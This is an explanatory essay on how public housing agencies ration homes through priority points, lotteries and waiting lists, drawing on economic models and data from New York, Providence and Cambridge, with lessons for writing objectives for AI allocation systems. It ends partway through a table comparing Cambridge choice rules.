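# What public housing allocation teaches about setting objectives for AI systems that ration scarce goods

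## The allocation problem and what an objective has to say

Public housing, also called social housing, is rental housing that governments or non-profit landlords let at below-market rents to tenants they choose by rule. Most rich countries have some. In the OECD's *Key Characteristics of Social Rental Housing* (2024), 39 of the 43 countries that answered a survey reported some form of social rental sector. A later OECD brief reports that social rental housing makes up less than 5% of all homes in around two-thirds of member countries. Demand far exceeds supply. In 2018 the New York City Housing Authority, the largest in the United States, had 175,636 homes and a waiting list of 209,180 households, according to *Allocation of the Limited Subsidies for Affordable Housing* (Been, O'Regan and Waldinger, 2019). The odds of winning in the city's lotteries for subsidised private flats were one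 in 592.

Somebody has to decide who gets a home and who goes without. Economists have worked on the question since at least 1979, when Aanund Hylland and Richard Zeckhauser posed the "house allocation problem" of assigning each person one house. Housing agencies have worked on it for longer, with their own rules, and some now give part of the decision to AI systems. Economists and agencies have left a long record of how people defined a good allocation and what resulted from the wording they chose.

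### Why agencies do not sell to the highest bidder

The textbook way to share out a scarce good is to raise its price until the number of buyers matches the supply. Public landlords hold rents below that level. More people then want homes than can have them, and some other rule has to determine who gets one, as Van der Vlist and Van Ommeren note in a study of Dutch public housing.

The case for holding rents down depends on counting some people's gains more than others'. In *Redistributive Allocation Mechanisms*, Akbarpour, Dworczak and Kominers (2023) imagine two people who want the same good house. One would pay $500,000 for it and the other $50,000. The first is more likely to be richer than to like the house ten times as much. Economists account for this with welfare weights, which set how much a gain to one person counts relative to the same gain to another. If people with high welfare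 weights tend to bid low, an auction gives the homes to those whose gains count least.

Akbarpour and colleagues conclude that free or cheap allocation is better when everyone eligible wants the good and giving that group an extra dollar does more good than any other use the agency could make of the money. It can also be better when a low bid is strong evidence of hardship. Elsewhere, and perhaps in most markets, they expect selling to be better even for a planner who cares a great deal about inequality. For example, a person who will pay only $1 for a cinema ticket probably just doesn't care for the film. Housing is a plausible exception because everybody needs it and what people can pay for it depends heavily on what they have.

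When price doesn't decide who gets housing, agencies order applicants by application date, chance or points, usually in some combination. Been and colleagues reproduce an example from Nashville, Tennessee, where the housing agency first shuffled its voucher list at random and then sorted it by score. Applicants got 4 points for being displaced, 3 for living in the county, 2 for having an elderly or disabled head of household, and 1 for being homeless. Some homeless people got more, based on an assessment of their vulnerability. Los Angeles later ranked homeless people using its own vulnerability questionnaire. A table like Nashville's is a priority system, a rule that orders applicants by recorded characteristics. It implies a judgment about who matters more, though people in Nashville may not have defended the points in those terms. Countries also set priorities differently. In the OECD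 survey, 12 countries used time on the list, 21 favoured people with disabilities, and Israel reported a lottery.

### Need, waiting time, match quality and refusals

Four quantities recur in nearly every scheme. The first is need, which *Design of Lotteries and Waitlists for Affordable Housing Allocation*, by Arnosti and Shi, defines in a model based on New York's lotteries. Each applicant has an outside option, which is the housing she would have without the allocation. The worse it is, the greater her need. If her outside option is worth α to her per period and a particular flat is worth v, she gains v − α per period by moving in. A worse outside option therefore raises her gain from every flat by the same amount.

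Match quality is about v: how well the home she gets suits her, compared with the other homes on offer. A flat near her job has a higher v than the same flat two hours away. Directing homes to the people with the greatest need goes by the name of targeting, and it can pull against good matching. Columbia Business School, in a plain-language account of Arnosti and Shi's work, gives the case of a lottery win that saves a family from homelessness but puts it miles from school, work and relatives. (Arnosti and Shi also prove theorems about when the two aims must conflict.)

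Waiting time is the easiest of the four to record, which surely explains some of its popularity. It also appeals to a sense that people should take turns. But critics cited by Been and colleagues argue that first-come, first-served lists favour people who hear about an opening quickly and can get away from work or children to apply.

Most applicants can turn down an offer, and a refusal rule determines what then happens to their place. In Arnosti and Shi's examples, Amsterdam let people keep their position after a refusal, while Minneapolis removed them after the second.

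An objective is the stated quantity or ordering that an allocation rule or algorithm is meant to improve. For example, the objective might be to house the neediest first or to maximize the total gain. A mechanism is the full set of rules that turns applications, choices and refusals into assignments. A mechanism can fail to achieve a sensible objective because applicants respond to the mechanism, not the objective.

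### Three applicants and two flats

Suppose an agency has two empty flats, X and Y, and three applicants. Ana sleeps in her car, Ben sleeps on his brother's sofa, and Cara rents a damp flat that she can just about afford. Each gain below measures how much better off an applicant would be in a flat than where they live now, on a common scale that no real agency has.

| Applicant | Need | Years waited | Gain from X | Gain from Y |
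|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | greatest | 1 | 9 | 7 |
| Ben | middle | 3 | 7 | 1 |
| Cara | least | 6 | 2 | 6 |

If the agency ranks applicants by waiting time and lets them choose, Cara picks first and takes Y, Ben takes X, and Ana stays in her car. The gains add up to 13.

If the agency maximizes the total gain, it puts Ana in X and Cara in Y, for a total of 15. Ben gets nothing, although he needs a home more than Cara does and has waited three times as long as Ana.

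Allocating by need means housing Ana and Ben, but it doesn't determine which home each of them gets. If Ana chooses first, she takes X and Ben gets Y, for a total of 10. If Ana gets Y and Ben gets X instead, Ana loses 2 and Ben gains 6, which raises the total to 14. Both assignments satisfy the instruction "house the two neediest", so an agency that gave only that instruction couldn't object to receiving the worse one.

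Welfare weights can combine need and total gain in a single objective, and the best allocation depends on the weights chosen. Let each point of gain to Ana or Ben count as w points of gain to Cara. Housing Ana in X and Cara in Y is then worth 9w + 6, and housing Ana in Y and Ben in X is worth 14w. The second is larger when w is greater than 1.2. So an agency that values gains to the two needier applicants a quarter more than gains to Cara should house a different pair from an agency that values all gains equally. An agency that leaves the weights out is still choosing a weight, because it sets w to 1.

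Ben may also refuse an offer. Suppose the agency allocates by need, Ana has taken X, and it offers Ben flat Y, which is worth 1 to him. If he keeps his place after a refusal and thinks a flat like X will come up soon, he compares 1 now with 7 times his chance of getting that flat. Ignoring the delay, he should refuse whenever that chance is better than one in seven. Ana, offered Y in the same position, should hold out for X only if her chance were above seven in nine. The agency can learn little from Ben's refusal about whether he needs a home, because his choice depends on how badly Y suits him and what he expects from the list.

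When Ben refuses Y, it goes to Cara. The agency set out to serve need, but this allocation has the largest total gain, 15, and leaves Ben, its second-neediest applicant, sleeping on a sofa. Suppose the agency now sends anyone who refuses an offer to the bottom of the list. Ben's chance of getting X falls, so he takes Y. The refusal rate improves, but the total gain drops to 10. Ben now has a home, and an agency that cares mostly about getting people indoors may think that worth the lower total, but it could not tell from the refusal rate that it had made this trade.

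### What the agency can see

The example states each person's gains, but a real agency would not know, for instance, that Y is nearly useless to Ben. It would know how long each person had waited and would have evidence of need, such as income, household size or an eviction notice. Akbarpour and colleagues build this divide into their model. Each person has a label that the agency observes, a willingness to pay that only the person knows, and a welfare weight that the agency has to guess from the other two.

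Asking people directly does not solve the problem, because they can exaggerate. Suppose the agency collects everyone's gains by questionnaire and picks the assignment with the largest reported total. Ben can report 9 for X when his true gain is 7. Putting Ana in Y and Ben in X then appears to be worth 16, which is more than 15, so he gets the flat. Ana can respond by exaggerating more. Akbarpour and colleagues make the equivalent point about hardship. If people who expect a low future income are offered better terms, everyone will claim to expect one.

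Prices keep such claims in check because overstating what something is worth to you costs money. Without prices, an agency has to learn from choices, and *Targeting Without Transfers* (Tokarski 2026) shows that choices can reveal only relative preferences. A fourth applicant, for example, might gain 0.9 from X and 0.7 from Y. The ratio between these gains is the same as Ana's, so the two applicants would make the same choice from any menu of flats, odds and bundles the agency might offer. No mechanism that relies on their choices can therefore detect that Ana's gain is ten times as large.

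An agency can look for a pattern linking need to selectivity. Tokarski cites evidence that lower-income applicants for affordable housing are less selective, meaning they are more willing to give up a preferred unit for better odds of getting any unit. Where that holds, the agency could run a shorter priority list for people who agree to take any suitable home. The list would draw in applicants whose need is real but hard to document, such as those in precarious informal living arrangements.

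The three applicants show how this can go right for one person and wrong for another. Suppose the priority list guarantees one of the two flats at even odds, while holding out gives a 60% chance of the flat an applicant prefers. Ana expects 8 from the priority list and 5.4 from holding out, so she joins. Cara also joins, because she expects 4 from the list and 3.6 from holding out. Ben expects 4 from the list and 4.2 from holding out, so he stays off it. Ana, the neediest applicant, gets priority, but Cara, the least needy, also moves ahead of Ben, who is choosy because Y is wrong for him. Tokarski cautions that the method helps only if flexibility predicts need strongly enough to make up for the worse matches it causes, and that in some settings a strong preference for one option is itself a sign of need.

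For the rest, agencies use proxies, which are measurable stand-ins for what the designer cares about. Rent burden, the share of income spent on rent, is a plausible proxy for need, but it can miss people who have no home of their own. Been and colleagues discuss a 2009 survey of nearly 1,000 applicants, who were less likely to be severely rent-burdened than other very poor renters in the same areas, probably because many were staying with family or friends and paying little or nothing. A score based only on rent burden would put Ben, who is sleeping on his brother's sofa, near the bottom.

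The length of a waiting list is a poor proxy for demand for a different reason. AIHW, Australia's official health and welfare statistics agency, warns in *Key data quality information* that lists also grow and shrink when authorities change their eligibility or priority rules. Figures that look more direct can also depend on these rules. Households in "greatest need" made up 84% of new public housing allocations in Australia in 2024–25, according to AIHW's *Entries, exits and transfers*. But the criteria for priority need differ between states, so the figure mostly shows that agencies are housing the people their own rules put first.

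### Three ways AI enters

An AI allocator is a system that scores or ranks people for a scarce good, or assigns it to them. The three main kinds differ in how much of the objective people have to write.

*On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) describes models for Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, that estimate whether a tenant will need homelessness services in the next 12 months, so that the county can give rental assistance to those at highest risk rather than to whoever applied first. The models, which draw on data from 2012 to 2023, identified future need at least 20% better than simpler methods and ten times better than random selection. Officials still have to decide whether use of homelessness services is the right thing to predict, since it misses people who become homeless without ever contacting a service.

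Others optimise a stated objective. People write down a quantity, and an algorithm searches for the assignment that makes it largest or smallest. In *Mechanism Design for Social Good*, Abebe and Goldner (2018) cite work by Kube and colleagues, who predicted how homeless families would fare under different services and used the predictions to reassign them, with some reduction in repeat homelessness. Here the assignment depends almost entirely on how the objective is worded, as it did when the agency with two flats chose between 15 and 14.

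The third kind works from a description of each case. A large language model can read households' files and pick which household should come first without using a formula. *Street-Level AI* (2025) examines such judgments in homelessness services, where many American communities use coordinated entry, which assesses homeless people in one process and ranks them for housing programmes, often by points from a questionnaire. A language model might take into account that Ben cannot get to work from Y. But nobody has written down which considerations it trades off against each other, so there is less to check.

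Alignment researchers, who study how to get AI systems to do what people intend, care about this because a stated objective rarely captures everything its author meant. A caseworker told to house the two neediest would probably see that Ana and Ben should swap flats. An optimiser given the same instruction would rank 14 no higher than 10. If it returns 10, that is a specification failure, a bad result produced by correctly following an objective that leaves out part of what was meant. Better data would fix a prediction error, such as ranking Ana too low because her records are missing. More data about Ben would not fix the specification failure, because the objective gives no value to where he lives.

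## New York and Providence: lotteries and waiting lists that lead to the same result

New York City fills newly built affordable flats by lottery, with a separate lottery for each building. Developers earn tax breaks by setting aside some of their flats at below-market rents. An applicant enters in a few clicks through a website, Housing Connect, and can enter as many lotteries as she likes. After the deadline, the system gives each application a random number, and the developer works through the applications in that order. An applicant's number in one lottery has no effect on her number in the next. In 2024 people filed some 6 million applications for about 10,000 flats, according to The Real Deal's *Housing lotteries frustrate landlords, tenants. Here’s how to fix them* (2026).

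*How should affordable housing be allocated?* (Arnosti and Shi, INFORMS, 2019) describes Providence, Rhode Island, as having a single waiting list for its public housing. Under the policy in the housing authority's 2017 annual report, an applicant who reached the top of the list got an offer in whichever development had the most vacancies. If she refused it, she went back to the bottom. Such rules vary from place to place because the US Department of Housing and Urban Development lets each local authority decide how many offers an applicant may refuse, according to its *Public Housing Occupancy Guidebook*.

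*How (Not) to Allocate Affordable Housing* (Arnosti and Shi, 2019) argues that New York's lottery and Providence's waiting list should lead to similar outcomes, even though one seems to reward luck and the other patience. Arnosti and Shi's longer paper on lotteries and waitlists proves this in a model.

### The model

In each time period, a fixed number of new applicants arrives and one new development opens, with homes for a fraction μ of that number. If μ is 0.1, there is one home for every ten new applicants.

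As before, an applicant gets α per period from her outside option and would get v from a flat. She draws a new v for each development from the same distribution as everyone else, independent of her α and her earlier draws. Only she knows her α and v. She stays eligible from one period to the next with probability δ. Otherwise a change in her life, such as a marriage or a job in another city, makes her leave the system and give up any flat she has. On average she stays eligible for 1/(1 − δ) periods, which is ten when δ is 0.9. Taking part requires time and paperwork, which reduce her payoff by c per period.

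Arnosti and Shi consider only mechanisms that treat all eligible applicants alike, so any targeting has to come from the applicants' own decisions about where to apply and what to accept. One system matches better than another if people at every level of need gain more from each home they get, net of participation costs. It targets better if its tenants come from worse housing. Total welfare is the average gain per home, with everyone's gains counted equally.

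### When to hold out for something better

Suppose taking part is free and an application succeeds with probability p. The applicant will have some threshold t, the value at which she is indifferent between taking a flat and holding out. Holding out must then be worth t − α per period to her, the same as moving into a flat worth t. It is worth something only because she may still be eligible next period, win, and find that the flat beats t. Adding up those chances over the time she can expect to stay eligible gives

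t = α + (δ/(1 − δ)) · p · E[(v − t)+]

where E[(v − t)+] is the average amount by which a new flat exceeds t, counting any flat below t as zero.

These numbers illustrate the model and don't describe any real city. Let v be uniform between 0 and 1, with α = 0 and δ = 0.9. The average excess is then (1 − t)²/2. If p is 0.05, the equation becomes t = 0.225(1 − t)², and t is about 0.16. She applies to 84% of buildings, and the average flat she accepts is worth 0.58, not much better than the 0.50 she would get from a random one. If p is 1, she gets any flat she asks for, t rises to about 0.63, and the average accepted flat is worth 0.81.

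Her tastes are the same in both cases, but anyone who inferred them from her applications at p = 0.05 would conclude she is happy to live almost anywhere. New York's odds are much worse than one in twenty. Arnosti and Shi count more than 70 new developments a year there, so someone who stays eligible for 18 months has a δ above 0.99. With δ at 0.99 and odds of one in 600, t is about 0.07.

If applying is free and everyone prefers every development to their current housing, then once supply is scarce enough, everyone applies everywhere and the lotteries no longer sort people at all. Random people get random flats, which is bad for both matching and targeting.

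### Why the list and the lotteries coincide

If New York drew its winners first, from everyone eligible, and then asked whether they wanted the flat, the winners who said yes would be exactly those who would have entered the lottery, so the result would be the same. A series of separate lotteries therefore amounts to a series of occasional, take-it-or-leave-it offers. Providence's waiting list works the same way, since an applicant waits, gets an offer she didn't choose, and starts again if she turns it down.

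The two systems differ only in when offers arrive, which is random in New York and fairly predictable in Providence. In the model, this timing doesn't affect an applicant's decision, which depends on her chance of getting at least one more offer before she loses eligibility. If each period she has a 90% chance of staying eligible (δ = 0.9) and a 5% chance of an offer (p = 0.05), that chance is 31%. A list on which each offer takes about eleven periods to arrive gives her the same chance, so her threshold for accepting a home is the same. Since both systems have the same number of homes to fill, they settle at the same chance of another offer. Applicants with a given level of need are therefore equally selective and equally likely to get a home under either system.

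### One number for every building

Suppose New York instead gave each applicant one random number that applied to every building. Someone with a good number could take any flat she wanted when it came up, so she would behave as if p were 1. Someone with a bad number would learn at once that she had no chance.

If everyone is like the applicant above, separate lotteries with p = 0.05 house 27% of applicants before they lose eligibility. A common lottery can house the same 27% by giving 36% of applicants a good number, because about three-quarters of those applicants find a flat above their threshold in time. The average flat is then worth 0.81 to its tenant instead of 0.58. Arnosti and Shi prove that a common lottery gives better matches than separate lotteries or a Providence-style list at every level of need. As δ approaches 1, the common lottery's matches approach the best that any system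 treating applicants alike could achieve.

When taking part is free, three other rules lead to the same outcome as the common lottery. One is a waiting list like Amsterdam's, on which people keep their place after refusing a flat. Another lets each person enter only one lottery in her life. A third gives everyone a ticket each period and lets them save up tickets to use together. The equivalence is perhaps least obvious for the single-entry rule. A person's choice of lottery matters only if her ticket will win, so she should act as though it will and save it for a flat she really wants.

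New York's separate lotteries and Providence's waiting list lead to similar outcomes, as do a common lottery and Amsterdam's waiting list. A rule's form is therefore poor evidence of its objective. Providence's list appears to reward waiting, but in the model it favours people who will take whatever comes up, as New York's lotteries do. If the model is right, an AI system trained on either city's assignments would learn any such tendency even though it isn't written in the rules. In the University of Minnesota's *Evening the Odds*, Arnosti suggests a better way to sort the systems, saying the important question is "Are we giving people choice?"

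### Who gets the homes

Choice also affects who gets housed. Under separate lotteries, people with worse outside options are less selective, so they enter more lotteries and win more often. A common lottery selects winners at random, and most of them eventually find a home they will accept, whatever their level of need.

This reflects a constraint on every system that treats applicants alike. A person in better housing can always copy the choices of a person in worse housing, so the agency can't reserve anything for the needier one. Arnosti and Shi write this as u(α) = ∫ π(x) dx, integrated from α upwards, where u(α) is the expected gain of someone with outside option α and π(x) is the chance that someone with outside option x gets a home. To raise the gain of the worst off, the agency has to house more people who are better off than they are.

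Matching and targeting unavoidably conflict when the pool contains many people with low need. Specifically, any system that matches better at every level of need targets worse if the number of applicants rises with the quality of their outside option and even the neediest have no reason to accept the worst possible flat. When everyone is desperate enough to apply for everything, there is no conflict, and a common lottery does at least as well on both matching and targeting.

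The size of the effect depends on who is in the pool. The table extends the illustration to two pools, keeping δ at 0.9 and the odds in the separate lotteries at one in twenty. In pool A, half the applicants have α = 0 and half have α = 0.5. In pool B, one in ten has α = 0, and the rest have α = 0.9 and would gain little from even the best flat. Within each pool, both systems allocate the same number of homes.

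| Pool and system | Neediest who get a home | Others who get a home | Share of homes going to the neediest | Average gain per applicant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, separate lotteries | 27% | 17% | 62% | 0.103 |
| A, common lottery | 24% | 21% | 53% | 0.135 |
| B, separate lotteries | 27% | 4% | 42% | 0.018 |
| B, common lottery | 11% | 6% | 18% | 0.013 |

In pool A, the neediest get fewer homes under the common lottery, but their expected gain rises from 0.159 to 0.191 because those who get homes get much better ones. An agency that tracked only the share of homes going to the neediest would record this as a failure. In pool B, the expected gain of the neediest falls from 0.159 to 0.093, and the average over all applicants falls too.

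### The shape of the tail

The distribution of outside options at the bottom determines which goal does more for total welfare. Let F(x) be the share of applicants whose outside option is worse than x, and f(x) the density of applicants at x. The distribution has a light left tail if F(x)/f(x) rises with x, and a heavy one if it falls. With a light tail, the people in the worst housing have fairly similar outside options, while with a heavy tail, some people are much worse off still, however far down one looks. Normal and uniform distributions have light left tails, and mirror images of the log-normal and Pareto distributions have heavy ones.

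Suppose again that even the neediest have no reason to accept the worst possible flat. Arnosti and Shi prove that if one system targets better than another, it produces more total welfare when the tail is heavy and less when the tail is light. With a heavy tail, a few people gain so much from any home that housing them outweighs everyone else's shorter commutes. With a light tail, the neediest applicant isn't much needier than the next, so it is better to give whoever wins a home that suits them. Good matching also produces more welfare, whatever the shape of the tail, if matching any applicant well is worth more than the difference in need between any two applicants.

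Arnosti and Shi think conditions in New York favor letting applicants choose, because income limits exclude people with the best outside options, those who qualify fall within a narrow income range, and the buildings are new and attractive. This is plausible, but income is a weak guide to α. The minimum-income rule may not apply to people with rental subsidies, and applicants include people living in shelters, so a shelter resident with a voucher can enter the same lottery as a clerk with a cramped but secure flat.

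The statistical evidence for more choice has a related weakness. Arnosti and Shi cite a simulation by Thakral, based on data from Pittsburgh, in which more choice was worth the equivalent of $2,572 per home per year. Waldinger found a smaller gain in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Both used models that tie the outside option to the logarithm of household income. Incomes among poorer households are roughly log-normal, so this assumption makes the outside option roughly normal, with a light tail. Arnosti and Shi warn that the reported advantage of choice could be an artefact of this functional form, and they suggest repeating the exercise with the square root of income, which would make the tail heavy.

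This should worry anyone who instructs an AI allocator to maximize total gain. Two teams could use the same instruction and the same records, and one could recommend choice and the other targeting, because one took logarithms and the other took square roots. The answer depends on the few people in the very worst housing, but income records hardly describe their circumstances, and most of the data would come from everybody else.

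### Screening by trouble

If targeting matters more, separate lotteries with free entry are still a poor way to achieve it. The best method in the model is to make taking part so burdensome that only the neediest do it. The idea goes back to Nichols and Zeckhauser, who showed in 1982 that restrictions and inconvenience can steer a benefit towards the people who need it most. Arnosti and Shi's version raises c, the burden of taking part, until there is a home for everyone still willing to take part. As δ approaches 1, the homes go to exactly the neediest fraction μ of applicants.

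The trouble tenants must go to uses up much of the benefit of the housing. The least needy tenant who still takes part is indifferent about it, because the trouble cancels her entire gain. A needier tenant keeps only the amount by which her old housing was worse than the least needy tenant's. The approach is worthwhile only if some people are far worse off than others, which is again the heavy-tailed case. Arnosti and Shi don't recommend it for housing, though they think it may be reasonable for discounted theatre tickets.

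It also assumes that c is the same for everyone. If richer applicants are better at forms or can more easily take an afternoon off, paperwork can screen out the wrong people. New York's process has plenty of paperwork, though nobody designed it as a test of need. Amsterdam News' *Mamdani aims to speed up NYC Housing Connect and housing courts* (2026) cites estimates by the Furman Center, a housing research group at New York University, that about half of applicants never engage with the documentation process and about 77% end up rejected. The "unengaged" half may include people whom the developer's agent never contacted, and neither figure measures how needy the people who dropped out were. But The Real Deal notes that rental vouchers can expire before their holders find a flat, so delay can harm the people a screen for need is supposed to favour.

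The city now plans to remove some of the trouble. It wants to cut the median time to lease a flat from 210 days to fewer than 100, partly by simplifying income checks. It could meet that goal with separate lotteries or a common one, and with good or bad targeting.

An agency could also check need directly. Chen and Li (2026), in *Dynamic Mechanism Design without Monetary Transfers*, study an agency that can verify an applicant's claim at a cost. The best policy they find admits people to the queue only if their reported need exceeds a cutoff, which changes with the state of the queue. When a home becomes available, it goes to the person in the queue with the highest reported need. The agency checks a claim only then, because an earlier check would be wasted if a needier applicant later displaced that person. But their model assumes that a check reveals need perfectly and that all homes are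 equally good, so the conflict between matching and targeting doesn't arise.

### Letting applicants trade choice for speed

Arnosti and Shi's results seem to leave an agency with either a system that offers choice or one that targets. Tokarski considers a much broader class of mechanisms without payments and finds that offering both systems at once is sometimes best.

He starts with what he calls the pure option mechanism, which offers one option for each kind of home and lets each applicant pick her favourite. For example, a city could hold one lottery per district and let each person enter one of them. Whether the agency can improve on this depends on how applicants' absolute values (how much they would gain from each home) vary with their relative values (how strongly they prefer one home to another). If people with more to gain tend to be choosier, the pure options are generally the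 best the agency can do. If they tend to be more flexible, the agency may do better by adding a bundle, which gives applicants a higher chance of getting some home if they give up control over which one. With two kinds of home, the best menu never needs more than one bundle.

The agency has no equivalent way to reward choosy applicants. Apart from leaving homes empty, every departure from the pure options gives applicants mixtures of homes, which appeal most to people who don't mind which home they get. So even if the agency knows that choosy applicants are needier, it can't use that information.

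The bundle also has a drawback, as a small example shows. Suppose a city has two districts and enough homes for one applicant in five, divided equally between the districts. Half of the applicants are choosy and value a home at 1 in one district and 0 in the other. The rest are flexible and value a home at V in their favourite district and 0.8V in the other. Preferences are split evenly between the districts. With one lottery per district, everyone has a 20% chance of a home in the district they want.

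Now the city adds a priority list with a 26.7% chance of a home in either district, which leaves a 13.3% chance in each district lottery. Flexible applicants join the list. Choosy ones have no reason to, since half of the list's homes are useless to them. The total gain rises only if V is greater than about 1.67, which means flexible applicants must gain over about two-thirds more from their favourite home than choosy applicants do. The threshold is this high because the list puts half the people it houses in the district they like less and takes homes from choosy applicants.

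Tokarski's priority list for people who will take any suitable home is a bundle of this kind, run alongside waiting lists for particular developments. Providence's rule also rewarded people who would go anywhere, but it did not let anyone wait longer for a particular place.

Tokarski's work also exposes the earlier model's assumption that a worse outside option adds the same amount to the gain from every flat. Gains of 0.9 and 0.3, for example, might become 1.9 and 1.3, which are proportionally much closer. The neediest applicants in that model are therefore always the most flexible. Tokarski treats this as an open question, and it could easily be false for particular groups. A woman hiding from a violent former partner may have both the greatest need and the fewest acceptable addresses. According to INFORMS, such people clearly benefit from more choice, while those willing to live anywhere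 may find their chances reduced.

### Applicants who differ in more than need

Both cities give some applicants priority. At one Manhattan building that Arnosti and Shi describe, half of the flats went first to residents of the surrounding district, 5% to municipal employees and 7% to people with disabilities. The district share has since fallen to 20% under a January 2024 legal settlement, according to *Will HPD resist the zombie calls to narrow the housing lottery door* (2026), published by Remapping Debate, whose editor was lead counsel for the plaintiffs.

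The model can accommodate this by treating each group as a separate pool. An agency could rank the groups by need and use a common lottery to order people within each one. For this reason, Arnosti and Shi argue that recorded characteristics can largely make up for the targeting lost when applicants can choose. That works to the extent that the records capture need, and they would miss Ben, who is staying on his brother's sofa. Giving some groups priority may also be too crude. Tokarski shows that when groups differ in which homes they value most, varying the mix of homes offered to each group is generally better than simply giving some groups a larger budget to spend at common prices.

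People also differ in how long they can wait, so the systems in New York and Providence are not equivalent. Someone who will stay eligible for many years does relatively well on a waiting list, while someone who expects to drop out soon does better in lotteries. The two cities could therefore be serving different people.

The assumption that values are independent across developments is even less realistic. Almost all applicants would agree that certain buildings are better than others. To the extent that they agree, choice cannot improve the matches, and a common lottery just gives the best buildings to the luckiest applicants. Arnosti and Shi expect their main conclusions to hold if buildings differ in quality as well as in fit. The conflict between matching and targeting relies only on equal treatment, but they haven't solved the full problem, because the pool of people still waiting would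 change after each good or bad building. Tastes also persist from one building to the next. If a man needs to live near a hospital in the Bronx, one building in Queens after another will be unsuitable for him, so the model probably overstates how soon he will be offered a suitable one.

Applicants may not even know their own v. In April 2026 a Furman Center brief on the lottery, with Arnosti and Waldinger among its authors, advised the city to collect more information about what applicants want and also put forward a citywide lottery. Remapping Debate objects that stated preferences mostly reflect which neighbourhoods people already know, in a segregated city that does little to tell them about others. It cites data on nearly 700,000 households from the lawsuit, in which about 85% of applicants made at least three-quarters of their applications outside their own district. Its editor takes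 this as evidence of what New Yorkers choose when they are free to. Arnosti and Shi's model suggests instead that people facing such long odds apply nearly everywhere, whatever they prefer. The application data can't show which explanation is right, because at odds of one in 600, people who are open to many neighbourhoods would submit much the same applications as people who are desperate for any home.

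## Cambridge, Massachusetts: estimating what applicants want from the choices they make

Cambridge, Massachusetts, ran a public housing list on which a household that wanted one building eventually had to give up its chance at the others. This made its choices useful evidence of what it wanted. An observer can learn little from the applications of people who can enter every lottery without giving anything up. Waldinger (2019), *Targeting In-Kind Transfers Through Market Design*, used the city's records to estimate how much households would gain from each building. Economists call this method revealed preference, because it infers what people want from what they choose. The paper then simulated what would happen if Cambridge adopted the rules of other American cities. The published article, Waldinger (2021), has the same title and method but many different numbers.

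### How the list worked

The Cambridge Housing Authority had about 2,450 flats, roughly half of them for families. A family first chose up to three developments from as many as thirteen and joined the waiting list for each. It could not easily find out how long the lists were. When the family neared the front of one list, often years later, the authority sent a letter giving the family's position on each list and asking it to choose one development. The authority then made a single offer in that development. A family that refused the offer lost its place and could not reapply for a year. A family could also lose its place by missing a screening appointment or failing to answer a letter.

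Everyone who lived or worked in Cambridge had equal priority, so the date of application set the order. Between 2010 and 2014, 1,726 such households applied for family flats with two or three bedrooms (1,725 in the published version). About one in four eligible households applied. Applicants' average income was $18,477, compared with $42,219 for all eligible households, and 84% of applicants used all three picks. By the end of the period, 573 had made a final choice and 163 had received an offer, so the estimates depend mainly on who applied and their initial picks.

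### Waiting time as a price

Tenants pay 30% of their income in rent whichever building they live in, so researchers can't use rents to infer which buildings they prefer. They can use waits instead, because applicants who choose a building with a longer list accept a longer wait to live there. Among applicants who got a home, the average wait ranged from about 1.6 years at one development to 3.75 years at another, and small buildings tended to have longer lists.

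To check that applicants respond to longer expected waits, Waldinger compared people who had picked the same three developments but applied on different dates. Lists grow and shrink partly by chance, so these people received letters with different positions on the same lists. Ten extra places on a list lowered the odds of choosing that development by about 23%. Applicants' incomes and race did not predict the positions in their letters, which is some evidence that the differences were due to chance.

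In the model, a home that arrives t years from now is worth

e^(−ρt) · (v − α)/ρ

to an applicant, where v − α is her gain per year, as in the New York model, and ρ is the rate at which she discounts the future. In the published estimates, a gain one year away counts for about 3.4% less than the same gain today. Suppose an applicant waits three years longer for building A than she would have waited for building B. Her gain from A must then be at least 11% larger than her gain from B.

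That figure depends on what she believes about her chances. Waldinger estimates that about 24% of applicants stop responding straight away and that the rest drop out at 22% a year. An applicant who foresaw this would wait the extra three years only if she gained about twice as much from A. The estimated patience therefore suggests that most applicants don't foresee dropping out. Some may not think about waits at all. In the records, someone who just ticks her favourite building looks like someone with strong tastes and great patience. Waldinger reran the analysis assuming that half of the applicants ignore waiting time. The estimated patience of the other half fell, but removing choice still had much the same effects.

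He also assumes that applicants drop out at random and at the same rate. This is hard to believe, because people without a stable address seem more likely than most to miss a letter and also more likely to need the apartment.

### Wanting any home and wanting a particular home

An applicant's gain from a development has two parts. In slightly simplified notation, her gain from development j is

[u(0.7y) − V(y + η)] + m_j

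Here y is her recorded income, and u(0.7y) is the value of living on what remains of it after rent. V(y + η) is the value of the best life she could arrange outside public housing with her income and hidden resources. The hidden resources, η, include things like help from relatives, and η can also be negative. The bracket is the same for all thirteen developments, and Waldinger calls it the value of assistance. The last term, m_j, is the match value, which depends on how well each development suits her.

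Suppose two applicants both get a match value of 2 from a small building and 1 from a large one. The first has a value of assistance of 10, so she gains 12 from the small building and 11 from the large one. With the patience estimated above, she would wait at most two and a half extra years for the small building. The second has a value of assistance of 1, so her gains are 3 and 2, and she would wait nearly twelve extra years. Waiting a long time and accepting few buildings is therefore evidence that a household has something decent to fall back on, though it may simply have strong tastes. To tell these explanations apart, Waldinger looks for patterns in the household's choices. If all its picks are in the same part of town, it probably cares about the area. He also uses the rates at which households with different incomes apply.

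In the 2019 draft's estimates, half of the applicants would take any of the thirteen developments over their current housing, and 15% would accept three or fewer. The median applicant would need $563 a year in cash to make up for getting her second choice instead of her first, and $1,180 a month to make up for getting her last choice.

Applicants who would accept any development had an average recorded income of $14,489, but Waldinger estimates that they had only $5,122 a year to live on outside public housing, including hidden resources. Those who would accept only one development had an average recorded income of $30,251 and an estimated $25,665 to live on. The gap between recorded income and estimated resources is more troubling among applicants with recorded incomes below $15,000. Those in this group who would accept only one development had an average recorded income of $8,454 but an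 estimated $24,872 to live on.

The extra $16,400 is inferred from applicants' choosiness, not observed. It may be about right for a woman living rent-free with her parents, but it would be badly wrong for a woman hiding from a violent former partner. The model allows for strong personal tastes, so it doesn't convert all choosiness into hidden money. But it assumes that, among people with the same recorded characteristics, those with the worst alternatives have no stronger tastes than the rest.

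### Removing choice

Waldinger then used Cambridge's homes and applicants to simulate other cities' rules, covering six choice systems and three priority systems. At one extreme, each applicant chooses one development and waits for it, which is close to what Cambridge did. At the other, she must take the first flat available anywhere or leave the list, as in Miami. The table compares these two systems under equal priority. The cash value of a home is the annual payment that would make a tenant as well off as the home does. Tenants in extreme need are those who would otherwise live on the model's minimum of $10 a day.

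| | 2019: one choice | 2019: no choice | 2021: one choice | 2021: no choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean tenant income | $18,252 | $16,903 | $16,953 | $14,217 |
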